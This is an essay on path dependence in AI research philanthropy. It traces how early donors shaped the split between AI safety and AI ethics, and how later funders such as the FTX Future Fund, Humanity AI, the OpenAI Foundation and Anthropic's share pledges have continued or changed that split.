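Path dependence is a process in which early events limit or tilt later outcomes, even after their original causes have gone. In a 1989 article, the economist W. Brian Arthur described one way this happens. When two technologies compete and each becomes more attractive as more people adopt it, small chance events among the first buyers can decide which one takes over the market, and the winner may be the worse of the two. If one person's choice doesn't affect anyone else's, such events tend to cancel out.

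In 2000 the political scientist Paul Pierson applied the idea to politics. He took four sources of feedback from Arthur's work: high start-up costs, skills gained through practice, the advantage of doing what others do, and the expectation that others will keep doing it. All four are plausible in research. A new institute is expensive to set up, and its staff become expert in particular methods. They find it easiest to write papers with people who use the same terms, and students prefer subjects in which they expect to find jobs. Pierson also warned against calling something path dependent merely because history mattered. Anyone who makes the claim has to show what keeps the process going.

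A simple illustration uses coloured balls in an urn. The numbers are invented and do not estimate the size of either field. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball, each representing a researcher in a different field. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. Each newcomer is therefore more likely to join the larger field. If r of the n balls are red, the expected number of red balls after the next draw is r + r/n, and their expected share is

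(r + r/n) / (n + 1) = r/n.

Red's expected final share always equals its current share, so it starts at 50%. A donor who adds five red balls at the start raises it to six out of seven, or 86%. If the donor waits until there are 50 balls of each colour, the same gift raises it to only 55 out of 105, or 52%. Individual runs vary a lot, but red ends up in the minority in only one run in 64 after the early gift, compared with almost a third of runs after the late one.

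The early gift matters much less if newcomers ignore the existing numbers and choose by tossing a coin. If we start again with six red balls and one blue, 100 newcomers would add 50 red balls on average, making red's expected share 56 out of 107, or 52%. That share would keep falling towards half as more newcomers arrived.

The effect of early money depends heavily on whether recruits follow the people who are already there, and also on the size of the donation. A donor who arrived when there were 50 balls of each colour and added 500 red ones would raise red's expected share from 50% to 92%.

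Nobody can directly observe whether the founding grants had a lasting effect on AI research. If they did, early grantees should still be prominent, people should still sort research into the founders' categories, and neither field should change much when a donor leaves.

### What became of the early grantees

The Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024, 19 years after Bostrom founded it. In its closing statement, the institute blamed Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which had frozen its hiring and fundraising in 2020 and later decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which had been part of the institute, had already left Oxford in 2021 to become independent, and one of the centre's staff later helped lead the drafting of Europe's code of practice.

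MIRI still exists, but since 2024 it has put warning the public and governments ahead of technical research. By then it had found new backers. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a forum post updated in January 2025, lists two gifts to MIRI in 2021: $15.6 million from an anonymous cryptocurrency donor and $4 million from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. In the same year the Future of Life Institute received a cryptocurrency donation of $665 million, more than 60 times Musk's original gift. The founding donors had kept both organisations going, or made them well known, before the cryptocurrency donors gave. This is the kind of feedback Pierson had in mind, although the later donors might have found these organisations anyway.

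Two companies with roots in the early donors' circle, OpenAI and Anthropic, now do much of the best-known safety research. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI equaled about a fifth of the $137 million in donations it received in its first four years, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). Dario Amodei, who had judged proposals for Open Philanthropy in 2015, later left OpenAI to help found Anthropic. Investors supplied most of both companies' capital, so the early grants probably had more effect on who worked there and what they worried about than on whether the companies grew.

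Several early institutions on the ethics side have lasted well. AI Now and Data & Society are still active, and the fairness conference is larger than ever. Etulain and colleagues name five projects that had grown or found new homes by 2022: the conference, The Markup, Tattle, CivilServant and DigiChina. DigiChina moved from the think tank New America to Stanford University with several years of funding. At least four of the five began outside the Harvard and MIT centres that had received most of the Initiative's money. However, the evaluators may have had less reason to comment on growth at centres that were already large.

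The Markup survived but did not remain independent. It joined CalMatters, a newsroom that covers California, in 2024. A few of the Initiative's other projects had closed by the time of the evaluation, which came too early to show how long the rest would last.

### Have the categories lasted?

AI Now's first grant from the Initiative, in 2017, funded research on bias, data collection and healthcare. Its latest large grant, from a coalition of foundations called Humanity AI, funds policy work on how AI affects labour, climate and government. Although the topics have changed, both grants concern AI systems already in use and who should be accountable for them.

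AI safety has changed more in its methods than in its definition. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the field grew from the equivalent of 300 full-time technical researchers and 100 non-technical staff in 2022 to about 600 technical and 500 non-technical in 2025. Non-technical staff rose from a quarter of the field to almost half. These figures are one writer's estimates and depend on which organisations count as working on safety.

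People who tally funding still separate AI safety from AI ethics. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* deliberately leaves out what it calls "near-term AI safety concerns", including fairness, privacy and effects on the labour market. This is a reasonable way to measure one field, but the post is also meant to help readers find funding, and a student who relied on it would find donors from only one side. This is a small example of how the division can persist without any new decision by a donor.

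When Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, it announced that it would keep choosing causes by the same three tests. It also said it had "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" starting in 2015 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

The meaning of "security" is less settled. Humanity AI uses the word as the heading for a priority that covers driverless cars and automated decisions about credit and lending. A researcher who studies unfair loans and another who studies stolen AI models could therefore both apply for "security" funding, though their work has almost nothing in common, so the shared word does not show that the agendas have merged.

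### When donors leave

The collapse of the FTX Future Fund was the most sudden loss of funding in either field. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that Sam Bankman-Fried's fund gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022. By comparison, Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million in all of 2023. When FTX failed in November 2022, the fund's staff resigned and wrote that it would be unable to honour "many committed grants", according to Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022).

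Some researchers at leading universities never received the money the fund had promised them, and others tried to return grants before a court could order them to, according to a Reuters report summarised by ABI, an association of bankruptcy specialists. The effects reached smaller funds as well. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* reports that in September 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports many individual safety researchers, had a shortfall of $450,000 a month. Across all its causes, effective altruism had lost several hundred million dollars a year that its members had expected to receive.

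Even so, the estimated number of people working on AI safety nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025. This is only weak evidence of path dependence, because ChatGPT and new money from governments and companies might have drawn people in regardless of what the founding donors did. The total also doesn't show how many researchers left when their grants disappeared.

In June 2024 Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, made a much smaller withdrawal, deciding to leave a few areas that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking. It did not drop any whole programme, and said that its leaders had spread their time too thinly. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Open Philanthropy, shared the news on the effective altruism forum in *An update from Good Ventures* (Berger, 2024). He wrote there that relying so heavily on one funder was a "structural risk", especially in work on global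 catastrophes.

One subject that lost support was whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally. Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore it, but Good Ventures did not plan to fund it. In *Has your organisation lost funding*, a forum discussion, someone from the research group Rethink Priorities guessed that the group had lost significant funding for this work because of the change. It had found some replacement money but no long-term commitment. In October 2025 Berger announced that Good Ventures was now open to funding the subject, and to a wider range of grants on right-of-centre AI policy.

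Moskovitz answered critics in the comments on *An update from Good Ventures*. He wrote that every cause he funded also took energy, which he considered limited, and gave the anxiety about retribution for his political spending as an example. One grantee complained that Open Philanthropy had discouraged work on two other safety funds that might have brought in new donors. Moskovitz accepted a good deal of responsibility for the lost time and, based on the grantee's account, accepted that his decisions were having "a chilling effect" on other people. Researchers may avoid a subject because they think the main donor dislikes it, so a 5% funding cut can affect more than 5% of the work.

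These cases suggest that the core of AI safety was secure by 2022, while subjects at its edge could still depend on one couple's preferences. Open Philanthropy responded by looking for more donors. When it became Coefficient Giving, it turned its programmes into funds that other donors could join. Donors other than Good Ventures gave more than $100 million on its advice in 2024, and more than twice as much by November 2025. But most of that money went to global health, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. The new structure had therefore done little by then to reduce AI safety's dependence on Moskovitz and Tuna.

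The ethics side changed more quietly when the Initiative stopped making grants in 2022. No single donor was as dominant there as Good Ventures was in safety. In 2025, several of the field's older backers returned with a much larger programme.

### Humanity AI

In October 2025 ten American foundations pledged $500 million over five years under the name Humanity AI, more than 18 times the amount pledged to the Initiative in 2017. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025) describes the aim as reducing rich developers' control over the technology. John Palfrey, the president of MacArthur, said, "The stakes are too high to defer decisions to a handful of companies".

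The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists five priorities: democracy, education, culture, work and security. Each Humanity AI member has to make grants in at least one of them. The statement mentions risks to national security and physical safety, but not the risk of people losing control of very capable systems. Its priorities are closest to the Initiative's old aim of giving more people a say in how AI develops, with much more attention to artists, teachers and workers.

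The member foundations will grant most of the $500 million themselves, in line with the shared priorities, rather than through a common fund. Outsiders will therefore find it hard to tell how much of this money the foundations would have spent on similar work anyway. A smaller pooled fund made its first awards in May 2026 (Mellon Foundation, *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, 2026).

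Both the donors and the grantees in Humanity AI's new funding show considerable continuity with earlier funding of AI ethics. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists ten grants of $500,000, including ones to AI Now, the Partnership on AI and Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute. A further $3 million pays for a project, led by Data & Society, that will bring people together in public libraries to discuss how their communities should use AI. These four awards account for $4.5 million of the first $8 million. Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and Omidyar Network, all members of Humanity AI, had also supported groups on the ethics side before.

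Humanity AI has also tried to reach applicants it didn't already know. It set aside another $10 million, more than half of the money it had announced for the pooled fund, for an open call in the summer of 2026. The Initiative gave out only 3% of its money by open call.

### Money from the AI companies

Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, recalls that the company's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving the technical problem of alignment. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, now considers that only one part of the work. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba compares AI with electricity, which became safe only after people had developed insulated wires, circuit breakers, building codes and independent testing.

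The foundation's resilience programme starts with four subjects: engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people. The first three would have fitted easily into Open Philanthropy's programme on global catastrophic risks. Discrimination is not on the list. In 2026 the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, and it plans to spend a combined $25 billion on resilience and medical research in the coming years.

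The OpenAI Foundation's People-First AI Fund belongs to neither old agenda, because its grants mainly help people use AI, while the founding donors paid people to study AI's dangers. The fund gave $50 million to 163 American non-profits in October 2026, according to the foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). Recipients include community services, arts groups and local news organisations, which can use the money to explore what AI could do for them and do not have to use OpenAI's products. An earlier round also totalled $50 million, most of which went to 208 community groups, according to the foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*.

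Anthropic's founders and staff could eventually give far more. When the company sold shares to the public in November 2026, it had already promised 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund. About half its staff take part in a donation programme in which the company adds up to three shares for each one they pledge. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, gives figures at several share prices. Valuing everything at the offer price of $83 makes them easier to compare:

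| Source | Approximate value at $83 a share | Who decides, and on what |
|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | The company; no timetable yet |
| Staff pledges | $20 billion | Individual employees |
| Company's match of those pledges | $46 billion | Follows the employees' pledges |
| Founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112 billion | Seven founders; recipients undecided |

These sums depend on the share price, and the largest is also the least certain. Anthropic's filing describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and some founders' shares may stay locked up until that November. Donors can also put shares into accounts that have no deadline for passing the money to working charities. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard,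 2026), Kumar Garg of Renaissance Philanthropy warns that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

Nobody knows how much of the money will go to work on AI. Many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, according to AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026), and that movement also favours global health. Animal charities told Pollard that they hoped for support too. But even 1% of the money in the first three rows would be about $1.4 billion, around four times the roughly $336 million total that *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* gives for Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants.

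Anthropic's early commitments give only a rough idea of its interests. They include $200 million to study and address the effects of AI on work, $150 million for fellows who help non-profits use AI, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco area. The company has also given $40 million to Public First Action, a political group that campaigns for AI safeguards. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says that safety research will mostly stay inside the company. The fund might instead make large donations to charities or give money directly to particular groups of people. The only problem the announcement discusses in any detail is disruption to workers' lives.

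### The old division, or a new one?

The stated priorities of Humanity AI and the OpenAI Foundation mostly repeat the old split between AI ethics and AI safety, and each could spend its whole budget without funding anyone from the other field. Humanity AI wants the public to have more power over the systems that companies are building and selling. The OpenAI Foundation puts most of its resilience programme into preventing accidents and misuse.

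Jobs are the main exception. Neither Open Philanthropy nor the Initiative made them a priority at first, but Humanity AI has made them one, the OpenAI Foundation has a separate programme on them, and Anthropic has already committed money. Donors with very different fears could now pay for the same survey of employers or the same trial of retraining. They may still disagree about what to do with the results, because Humanity AI wants AI to improve people's work rather than replace it, while the companies behind the other funding sell software that can do both.

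Some donors had crossed the boundary between AI ethics and AI safety before the newest money arrived. EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory that studies how AI models make decisions, has received grants from both Open Philanthropy and Omidyar Network, according to the Chronicle's history of AI philanthropy. In 2024 Omidyar Network, one of the Initiative's two largest donors, also bought a stake in Anthropic, saying it wanted to help the company keep its ethical commitments.

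A different division could become more important, between donors whose wealth comes from AI companies and donors who want to limit those companies' power. The OpenAI Foundation wants independent institutions to test AI models, but much of its wealth depends on OpenAI's success. Tests showing that OpenAI's models are unsafe might reduce the value of the foundation's assets. Anthropic's staff would face the same conflict of interest if they funded outside scrutiny of Anthropic. Such donors can still support honest research, but their grantees would need strong protection from them.

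This division is not clear-cut either. Omidyar Network belongs to Humanity AI and owns part of Anthropic. The Rockefeller Foundation, an early backer of Gebru's institute, has joined the OpenAI Foundation in a $50 million programme to help cities use AI in public services.

How long the effects of early funding last will depend largely on whom the new donors ask for advice. Coefficient Giving already has staff, research and a list of grantees to offer them, and Berger said in July 2026 that it might "grow a lot", though he did not expect it to dominate. If Anthropic's employees turn mainly to people they know from effective altruism, their money will go through the network that the founding donors helped to build. If they choose for themselves, or give mostly to food banks and malaria charities, the early grants will have had little influence on the largest sums yet promised by people in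 AI.
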